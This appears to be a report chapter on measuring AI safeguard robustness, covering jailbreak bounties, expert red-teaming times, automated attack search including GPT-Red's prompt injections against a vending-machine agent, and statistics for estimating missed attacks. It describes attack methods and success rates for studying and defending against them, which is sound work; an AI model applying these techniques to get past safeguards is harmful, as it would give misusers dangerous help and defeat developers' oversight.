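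OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. For GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that obtained answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. A team that needed several jailbreaks to answer all ten could win $10,000. The next bounty, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered the same top prize for a prompt that obtained answers to five questions, but it covered only one product, Codex Desktop.

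In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

A larger prize gives testers a reason to work longer. Suppose a tester values an hour of work at $100 and expects a one-in-ten chance of winning. A $25,000 prize justifies up to 25 hours of work, and a $50,000 prize justifies up to 50. A criminal group with a lot to gain might work far longer.

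Bounties attract people a developer might never think to hire, and participants generally attack the product as ordinary users see it. A winning entry is therefore strong evidence that other outsiders could get past the safeguards. An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be good or few people may have tried. Participants who give up have no reason to report how long they spent, whereas a developer can ask contracted testers to log their hours.

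The two methods also differ in timing. Contracted testers can start weeks before release. OpenAI invited people to attack GPT-5 after deploying it, and announced the GPT-5.6 programme on 9 July 2026, the day it published that model's system card. Bounties that open at release can shorten the detection lag, but they can't prevent the exposure window.

### Time as a measure of robustness

The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass or fail result could not distinguish between systems. In December 2025 it therefore also reported how long its experts took to find the jailbreaks. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, that time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

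Davies gave the times behind this comparison as about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so ten minutes is roughly how long it takes to try a known attack. A good scan before release could have found the same weakness. The seven hours presumably included a search for something new. Blocking one well-known attack may account for much of the 40-fold increase.

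The institute also notes that its measure records whether the model complied with harmful requests, but not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

Even so, seven hours is a real improvement, and Davies attributes it to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. In a competition run by the institute and Gray Swan, people attacked many models, and the more capable models were only slightly more robust. The summary of Davies's talk gives an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. Some researchers had hoped that greater capability alone would make models harder to jailbreak.

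Investment in safeguards has been uneven. On one model, the testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies thinks this unevenness helps explain why a system card can report strong safeguards while people on social media break the same model within hours of its release. The people testing for the system card and those on social media may be asking the model for different things.

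### GPT-5.5

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak obtained prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received for the retest had a configuration problem, so OpenAI released the model without an independent check of the changes.

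Other outside experts tested the same model's cyber and biological safeguards. In biology, persistent attacks got past the model's training, but the separate safety classifier caught the most serious ones. OpenAI says the configuration it launched blocked every high-severity jailbreak it had verified from these campaigns, in both areas.

A retest should at least show that the attacks testers have already reported no longer work. Blocking those attacks doesn't show how long the same testers would need to find another.

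### GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily than any of its earlier models. It brought in four private organisations and AISI to test the model, and also ran an automated search that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

The private organisations received access on 3 June 2026 and tested for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. They already knew OpenAI's policies and the general design of its safeguards from working with it on earlier releases. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as reports came in, and says it mitigated all the findings before launch. It also kept testing during the model's preview period. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the private organisations found or how many hours they spent, so it is hard to judge how much their testing achieved.

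Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. They also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

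OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. It doesn't say that AISI had retested the final safeguards and failed to break them. AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI released the model knowing this.

OpenAI went ahead partly because it assumes any model will have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and costly to find. It also relies on account enforcement to catch people who repeatedly seek dangerous help. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target without human help. Jailbreaking it would therefore help a criminal less than jailbreaking a stronger model.

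OpenAI also set its safeguards conservatively. They block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and the company accepts that this inconveniences some legitimate users. AISI's experts could still often bypass the safeguards within hours.

### Why the times are hard to compare

The published times look like points on a single scale, but the tests behind them differed in several ways.

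| Model and type of misuse | Expert time to a jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two models, biological | About 10 minutes | Testers used a public attack they already knew |
| Newer of the two, biological | More than 7 hours | The attack worked about as well as the earlier one |
| One leading model, biological | About 5 hours | The same model took about 10 minutes for other harms |
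| GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Often within hours | Grey-box access, with a success in every round |

GPT-5.6 may have been more robust than GPT-5.5 despite the results in the table. AISI's testers could see the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning while they attacked GPT-5.6, which probably saved them a lot of time. OpenAI does not say what access they had for the six-hour result on GPT-5.5.

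Towards the end of the 2025 project, AISI's testers could still find universal attacks on the biological safeguards, but they set off many moderation flags doing so, and OpenAI had turned off bans for them. An ordinary user who set off as many flags would probably have lost the account before finishing, so the hours the testers spent understate the difficulty for that user. Those hours are a better guide to the difficulty for an attacker who can keep replacing accounts.

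The time needed to break a model depends heavily on the kind of harm and on the testers' experience. On one model, it took five hours for one kind of harm and ten minutes for another. AISI and the private organisations apply what they learned from each OpenAI model to the next, and Davies says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If testers became twice as fast between two models and still needed six hours for each, the second model would be about twice as hard to break.

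Chance also affects these times to a jailbreak, because each comes from only one or a few successes. If testers had the same small chance of success in every hour of work, a single jailbreak after six hours would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. When two models are measured once each, a 40-fold difference is probably large enough to be meaningful, but a difference between five hours and seven is too small to rule out chance.

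Davies calls time a rough metric and says the team is working on better ones. Until those exist, time is most useful for comparing successive versions of one system when the testers, access and definition of success stay the same.

### GPT-6 Astra

The tests OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, look better. Four private organisations again tried to break the safeguards and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criterion.

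The outside testers' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there were none. To qualify, a jailbreak had to preserve the model's abilities as well as unlock prohibited behaviour, which was a stricter criterion than the first filter for GPT-5.6. The new jailbreaks described earlier came from OpenAI's own staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

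SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a fixed set of questions against Astra's biological safeguards. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The test measures which requests OpenAI has chosen to block, but gives little information about how hard it would be for a determined person to get around the safeguards.

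OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing includes no results from AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed a post about Astra, but it covers unauthorised attacks that the model carried out in simulations. The latest post with jailbreaks in its title is from February and introduces an automated attack technique. It is therefore not publicly known whether AISI's experts could still break the safeguards within hours. This matters more for Astra than for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

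### Do the fixes make the next attack harder?

The case for this kind of testing is that it makes attacks harder, even if it never makes them impossible. The 2025 work on biological safeguards is a good example. AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger over the project, and by the end its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get through. Most people who want to misuse a model lack the testers' skill and access.

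Some fixes also deal with more than one attack. Correcting a faulty product configuration, for example, can block every attacker who would have exploited it. Anthropic gave government researchers in the US and UK access to its Claude models and classifiers at different stages of development, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the researchers found universal jailbreaks, among other weaknesses, and that Anthropic responded by changing the classifiers' architecture as well as improving particular filters. Anthropic later had its own staff and outsiders red-team the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.

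The results for GPT-5.6 are much less reassuring. If AISI could find a universal jailbreak after every round of repairs, often within hours, the repairs may have blocked individual attacks but left many similar ones working. Davies also warned in 2025 that defenders were "a long way from cracking it" when dedicated attackers keep improving.

The time testers need to find the next jailbreak would help show what the fixes achieve. If the same testers, with the same access, needed 6 hours in the first round, 12 in the second and 30 in the third, the fixes would be making attacks scarcer. If they needed about six hours every time, the developer would be removing attacks one by one from a large supply. OpenAI could report these times for each round without revealing anything useful to attackers. For GPT-5.6, it said only that AISI often needed hours.

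On the evidence so far, the optimistic view seems right for biology and doubtful for cyber misuse, at least up to GPT-5.6. One likely reason for the difference is that security professionals need much of the same help as attackers, so a developer can't simply block the subject. On OpenAI's sets of difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The sets contain different examples, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with AISI's results.

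In July 2026, OpenAI had good evidence that its safeguards still contained universal jailbreaks that nobody had reported. Another round of testing would probably have found some of them, but it would also have delayed the release, and given AISI's record, there was little reason to expect the round after that to find none. OpenAI chose to release the model and continue red-teaming, with a rapid-response team to deal with any problems that were found.

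## Automated search for new attacks before release

Skilled testers are scarce, and each can try only a limited number of ideas in a day, so developers also use programs that look for new attacks without a person directing each attempt. Like human red-teamers, these programs adapt when an attack fails, and they can run for as long as the developer pays for the computing.

### How the search works

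Most automated searches have an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is usually a language model that writes prompts, the target is the system under test, and the judge is a model or program that scores the target's replies.

Suppose a school wants to test the homework tutor described earlier, which should give only hints. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the complete solution to an equation, and writes a first prompt. The tutor replies with a hint. The judge gives this reply 2 out of 10 because the hint revealed one step of the solution. The attacker receives the reply and the score, then writes another prompt. This repeats until the tutor gives a full solution or the budget runs out.

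A graded score speeds up the search because it separates near misses from complete failures. HackAgent, the open-source toolkit that Franco used against Anthropic's models, follows this pattern by running an attacker model against a target under a chosen attack algorithm and scoring the replies.

OpenAI searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6 using optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and search at test time. It doesn't describe its versions in detail, but the terms have common meanings.

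Optimisation-based search starts with a prompt and changes it in small steps, keeping the changes that raise its score. It works best with a fine-grained score. A developer can compute one from its own model's internals, which an outside attacker usually can't access.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the attacker model itself. Training rewards the model for successful attacks, so its attacks improve over many rounds. This training takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker can then produce new attacks with little compute and may also work against targets it wasn't trained on.

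Search at test time uses computing to attack one particular target, without training the attacker model further. The program tries many prompts, follows up the promising ones and drops the rest. It has to start again for each new target unless someone keeps the results. Developers can combine search with training, for example by running a long search with a trained attacker.

Unlike a known-attack scan, a search produces attacks not in any library. Once staff confirm that a new attack works, they can add it to the library, and later scans will test for it. Searches are worse than scans for comparing two versions of a model, though, because a search may try different attacks each time. If it finds nothing on the second version, the safeguards may have improved, or the search may have missed attacks that still work.

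For years, automated red-teamers struggled to find attacks that were both new and effective. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that they often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. OpenAI's researchers used capable models to brainstorm goals for the attacker, judge whether attacks succeeded, and measure how varied they were. The accompanying paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains why prompt injection was especially hard to automate. A jailbreaker wants harmful output, but someone using prompt injection may want anything the user didn't ask for, even a reply in another language, so no single judge could cover every goal.

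### The GPT-5.6 campaign

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100 equivalents. This unit converts the work of different chips into hours on the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. The total is roughly what 1,000 A100s could do in a month.

OpenAI then tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, the cybersecurity benchmark mentioned earlier, to see whether a jailbreak worked on many different tasks and whether it made the model worse at them. The attack success rate here is the share of tasks an attacker could complete with the model while getting past every safeguard, across hundreds of steps in which the model uses software tools. OpenAI published the results for the best universal jailbreak the search had found.

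| What OpenAI tested on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the first safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further protections | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, since the first two figures differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The first safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise have completed, but an attacker who could finish one task in ten would still have had a very useful tool. OpenAI used the result to decide how to strengthen the safeguards, and the success rate then fell to zero.

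That 0% applies to one attack on one benchmark, and AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their tests. OpenAI doesn't report how the other jailbreaks from the search performed after the fixes, or any second search of the same size against the strengthened safeguards. The success rate of the best attack from such a search would better measure what the fixes achieved, because a real attacker would stop using a blocked jailbreak and look for another.

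The length of the tasks also makes 0% easier to reach. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, a single block ends it, and the safeguards have a 1% chance of catching the jailbreak at each step. The attacker would finish about 13% of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete (0.99²⁰⁰). If a fix raised the chance to 5%, the attacker would finish fewer than one in 10,000, even though each step would still get through 95% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real chance per step. A safeguard like this could be good enough against cyberattacks, which need long sequences of work, but it would offer much less protection where a single answer does the damage.

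### GPT-Red

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to attack its own products before GPT-5.6. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red-teamer for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a much stronger attacker. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished assistant.

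GPT-Red trains through self-play against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. Each exercise is a realistic scenario that specifies what GPT-Red may control, such as an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender fails. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

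By the end of this training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because outsiders could misuse a model built to attack other models.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of a public prompt injection contest. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts. GPT-5.1 was also an older model that had done badly on known prompt injections. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red searches a fixed set of scenarios more thoroughly than people do, but the contest didn't test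 whether it would come up with new scenarios itself.

In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5, which had only been told to act as an attacker, on ten scenarios about stealing data from a coding agent. It succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so the special training helped.

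An early version of GPT-Red provides the best evidence that automated search can discover new methods of attack as well as new wordings. It found a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that it succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A scan for known attacks could not have revealed this weakness in GPT-5.1, because no library contained the attack.

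GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or from OpenAI. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and says the model didn't become safer merely by refusing more. But the attacker controls only a single message in these tests, so they give little information about attacks that build up over a conversation. OpenAI also trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model should do better against GPT-Red than against an attacker it hasn't trained with.

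Training against GPT-Red seems to help against other attackers too, though by less than GPT-Red's own scores would suggest. OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the share of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell about eighteenfold. On the Gray Swan attacks described earlier, the success rate fell only about threefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, or about three and a half times if the results for 15 tries are converted into a rate per try, assuming the tries are independent.

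### Astra's refusal rates

Attacking models such as GPT-Red also wrote the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests described earlier. On the cyber tests, OpenAI reported refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had told the attacking models to jailbreak earlier GPT models.

Astra also improved in the multi-turn jailbreak test mentioned earlier. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and says they were quite different from the ones it had used. GPT-5.6 Sol had done no better than recent models in the same kind of test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on the classifiers and other systems around the model, but for Astra it put more effort into the model's own refusals. A model that refuses more reliably may still stop a jailbreak that the classifiers miss.

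OpenAI estimates that the target model used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to reply during the search against Astra and its safeguards together. This figure leaves out the computing used by the attackers and their helper models, and OpenAI says that GPT-Red and other new attackers achieve more with the same computing. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6, and GPU-hours are a poor way to compare the thoroughness of two searches. The number of distinct jailbreaks found per thousand GPU-hours would be more useful, especially if it fell as the search went on, but OpenAI doesn't publish it.

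A refusal rate can also fall again with the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on their system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. thezvi judges that this only partly fixed the problem. Testing before release caught the regressions, but Astra's 91.5% may not hold for its successors.

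### What the search can miss

Automated search is better at combining known attack methods than at inventing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack programs that mostly recombined published methods but still beat all the originals. How much this limits the search depends on the attackers a developer expects. Most attackers probably also rework known methods, as with the low-cost jailbreaks from FAR.AI's leaderboard, which came from recombined public material. Automated search should find many of the same attacks. Human testers are more likely to notice weaknesses that known methods don't target, like the configuration faults that AISI's team found in OpenAI's products. GPT-Red's new class of attack shows that programs can also go beyond recombination, and they may do so more often as models improve.

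The judge is another weak point. Scoring errors distort the result of a scan, but in a search they also affect which attacks the program tries next. When few attacks work, false successes can outnumber real ones, and the program then builds mostly on attacks that failed. With reinforcement learning, the attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. If the judge misses real successes, the program abandons a line of attack that was working.

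OpenAI improved the grading for its tests with GPT-Red to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. It also warns that its multi-turn jailbreak test becomes noisier as the number of attempts grows, because both the model and the grader have to be right every time. A grader that wrongly reports harm in 1% of cases would probably fail a perfectly safe model at least once in 100 attempts. The CyberGym test largely avoids this problem because it counts completed tasks, so nobody has to judge whether a reply looks dangerous.

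An automated search also tests only for the harms its designers specify. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a search that looked only for ways to recover the private reasoning a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. Someone could use this reasoning to train another model with similar abilities and none of the safeguards. The automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. GPT-6 Astra was vulnerable to these attacks even though it had high refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra resisted them, but OpenAI saw regressions in its jailbreak resistance. Developers need a separate search for each kind of harm they worry about, and no search will be designed for a harm that nobody has thought of.

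### Search by attackers

Attackers can automate their work too. The AI Security Institute showed that outsiders can build such tools when it published its own automated attack technique in February 2026. The developer has some advantages. Its searches can use the same inside information as its staff, and an outside search sends many suspicious requests, so the attacker may lose the account. But the developer has to finish most of its search before release and cover many kinds of harm, while an attacker can start at release, continue for months and concentrate on one kind of harm.

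Developers can reduce this disadvantage by continuing to search after release. OpenAI said it would run automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 continuously while the model was in use, and it also searched for weaknesses in Atlas when people were already using it. If a developer finds an attack and the fix takes effect before anyone else uses the attack, the exposure window is zero. If an attacker finds it first, the developer must either find it independently or detect it in the model's traffic.

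## Estimating what pre-release testing has missed

At the end of testing, a developer may have thousands of failed attacks and no successes, or a list of jailbreaks it has found and fixed. In either case, other attacks may still work. Before deciding what to claim, the developer can use the test results to calculate an upper limit on how common those attacks are likely to be.

### What a clean run allows

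Suppose testers make *n* attempts against a system and all of them fail. Suppose also that every attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the usual convention is to reject any *p* that gives the run a chance of less than 5%. The highest value left satisfies

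(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* attempts with no successes, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That limit allows an average of up to 300 successes in a million later attempts. To keep the expected number of successes below one in *N* later attempts, the developer needs about 3*N* tests without a success, or three million for a million later attempts. A popular service may receive more attacks than its developer could run before release.

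Only independent attempts count towards *n*. A developer who sends 100 prompts 100 times each has made 10,000 attempts but has learned little about how the model will respond to a new prompt. For new prompts, *n* is closer to 100 and the limit closer to 3%. The limit also rises if the scorer misses real successes. If it recognises only 90% of them, the developer in the example needs about 333 attempts instead of 300 to keep the same limit.

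The count of attempts restarts after each fix, because earlier attempts tested a different system. Rerunning the attacks that the developer has just blocked adds almost nothing to the new count.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test run, one with no harmful output, should change our estimate of how often a model produces harmful output. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts. A clean run of 138 prompts doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate, and one of 458 prompts raises them tenfold. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set, raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

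### Methods that testers haven't seen

A developer who has found and fixed several attacks can use a different calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen. That chance is roughly the share of items so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

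Suppose testers record 40 successful attacks, which staff sort into 12 methods, and six of those methods appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack uses a method outside the 12 is then about 6/40, or 15%. The testers came close to missing each of those six methods, so they probably missed others that are equally rare.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of what repairs can achieve. If the 40 successes came from 10,000 attempts, the success rate before fixes was 0.4%. Blocking all 12 methods completely would cut the rate to about 15% of that, or 0.06%, which is 600 successes per million attempts. Fixes often stop only some versions of a method, so the real rate would probably be higher.

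Forty successes are too few for a reliable estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same statistics to false statements by language models, gives a bound on the error that holds with 95% probability. The bound is about eight percentage points with 4,000 successes but 83 points with 40, which is too wide to be useful. The typical error is smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible mix of methods, but 15% is still only a rough indication.

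The estimate also depends on how staff sort the attacks. If they divide the same 40 into narrower methods, more methods will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Testers should log repeated successes as well as new ones, because if a bounty program accepts only the first report of each method, every method in its records appears once and the estimate comes out at 100%.

### When later attackers differ from the testers

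Both calculations assume that future attacks are drawn from the same distribution as the tests, but attackers may have more time than the testers, different skills or different goals. They also learn from each failure, so an attacker's hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Most people who try a jailbreak, however, are probably less skilled than paid testers, and for them a limit based on the testers' results is too high.

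The largest errors in these estimates come from users sharing attacks. Suppose one attempt in a million finds a certain jailbreak. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly miss it, but on a service that receives a million attempts a month, someone would probably find it within a month or two. If that person posts it online and 5,000 people copy it before the developer blocks it, it succeeds another 5,000 times. The success rate in testing helps predict how long the first discovery will take. After that, the number of successes depends on how many people copy the attack and how quickly the developer responds.

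More tests won't solve this, but better testers can help. Kaur compares how often a test would succeed against a weak system and against a strong one. If a team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team would break the strong system 85% of the time, even five failed attempts in a row would raise the odds less than eightfold. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has published measured rates for a real team.

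Outsiders can't tell how much weight to give the private testers' clean result on GPT-6 Astra. That depends on how often the same organisations would have broken a weaker system under the same criterion, and OpenAI didn't say how many times they broke GPT-5.6. If AISI failed to break a system, the result would be easier to interpret, given its record.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed attacks. Because a model's replies vary, a prompt that has failed so far may still have, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on the next try. The team measured this chance for every prompt in a small test set, then studied how the highest chance grows as the set gets larger.

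They found that if *p* is the highest chance of success of any prompt in a set, −ln *p* tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The method fits this pattern to the ten most successful prompts in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. The table gives an invented example in which −ln *p* halves at each step.

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the best prompt | Chance that the best prompt works on one try |
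|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 such prompts once would probably see no successes, but someone with 100,000 could expect the best one to work more than a third of the time.

The team tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false reassurance.

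Most of these forecasts concerned the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team counted real replies instead. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

With an error of up to a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, and a developer might release a model in the first case and hold it back in the second. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They note that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts would have to extend about six orders of magnitude.

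Tests miss attacks partly because real use involves far more attempts, and the method addresses this cause. It assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. It may be more useful for deciding where to search next. Jones and colleagues used it to choose which of two attacker models should get a fixed computing budget. The choice was right 63% of the time overall, not much better than the 54% from always picking the more common answer, but it was right 79% of the time when the two options differed more than a hundredfold.

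### Replaying ordinary conversations

Developers of widely used models also have records of real conversations, which they can replay with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. Software takes recent conversations with an older model, strips out identifying details and deletes the last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and an automated grader checks it for undesired behaviour. The share of replacements that show such behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it after release.

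OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5 to forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur. Staff recorded the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and made those for the other versions retrospectively. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines 11 cases where a rate changed by at least half after release. The simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of them, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the team could compare the two.

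The system card for GPT-5.6 gives a lower median error, 1.2, for disallowed content such as harassment. OpenAI obtained this figure by simulating GPT-5.5, which was already in use, and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's actual rates. It therefore measures only how accurately the replay reproduces known behaviour, and leaves out any change in what people ask once they have a new model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The 1.5 figure is the better guide to how far a forecast may be off.

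For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5 had produced. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A developer could not get these rates from red-teaming, because testers choose requests meant to cause trouble.

Replaying old conversations makes the method weak against new attacks. Users wrote the messages for an older model, so they can't include an attack invented later for the new one. The simulation also replaces only the last reply, so a user can't react to a refusal and try again. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime may well have opted out. The method might still reveal that a jailbreak already common among users works better on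 the new model.

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, something at exactly that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

### Closed trials and public exposure

Anthropic has tested one type of defence both in private and in public, which makes it possible to check how reliable a clean result was. Its constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed trial of a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received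 ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and only four on the hardest. The prototype was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

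Anthropic then built classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a system that blocked information about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

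The rule of three suggests that the public result is consistent with the closed trial. If every hour counts as one attempt, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours still allows a rate as high as one in about every 1,600 hours. At that rate, the public's 3,700 hours would have produced about two, and they produced one. The closed trial was therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it could not rule out a few hundred people finding one within a week.

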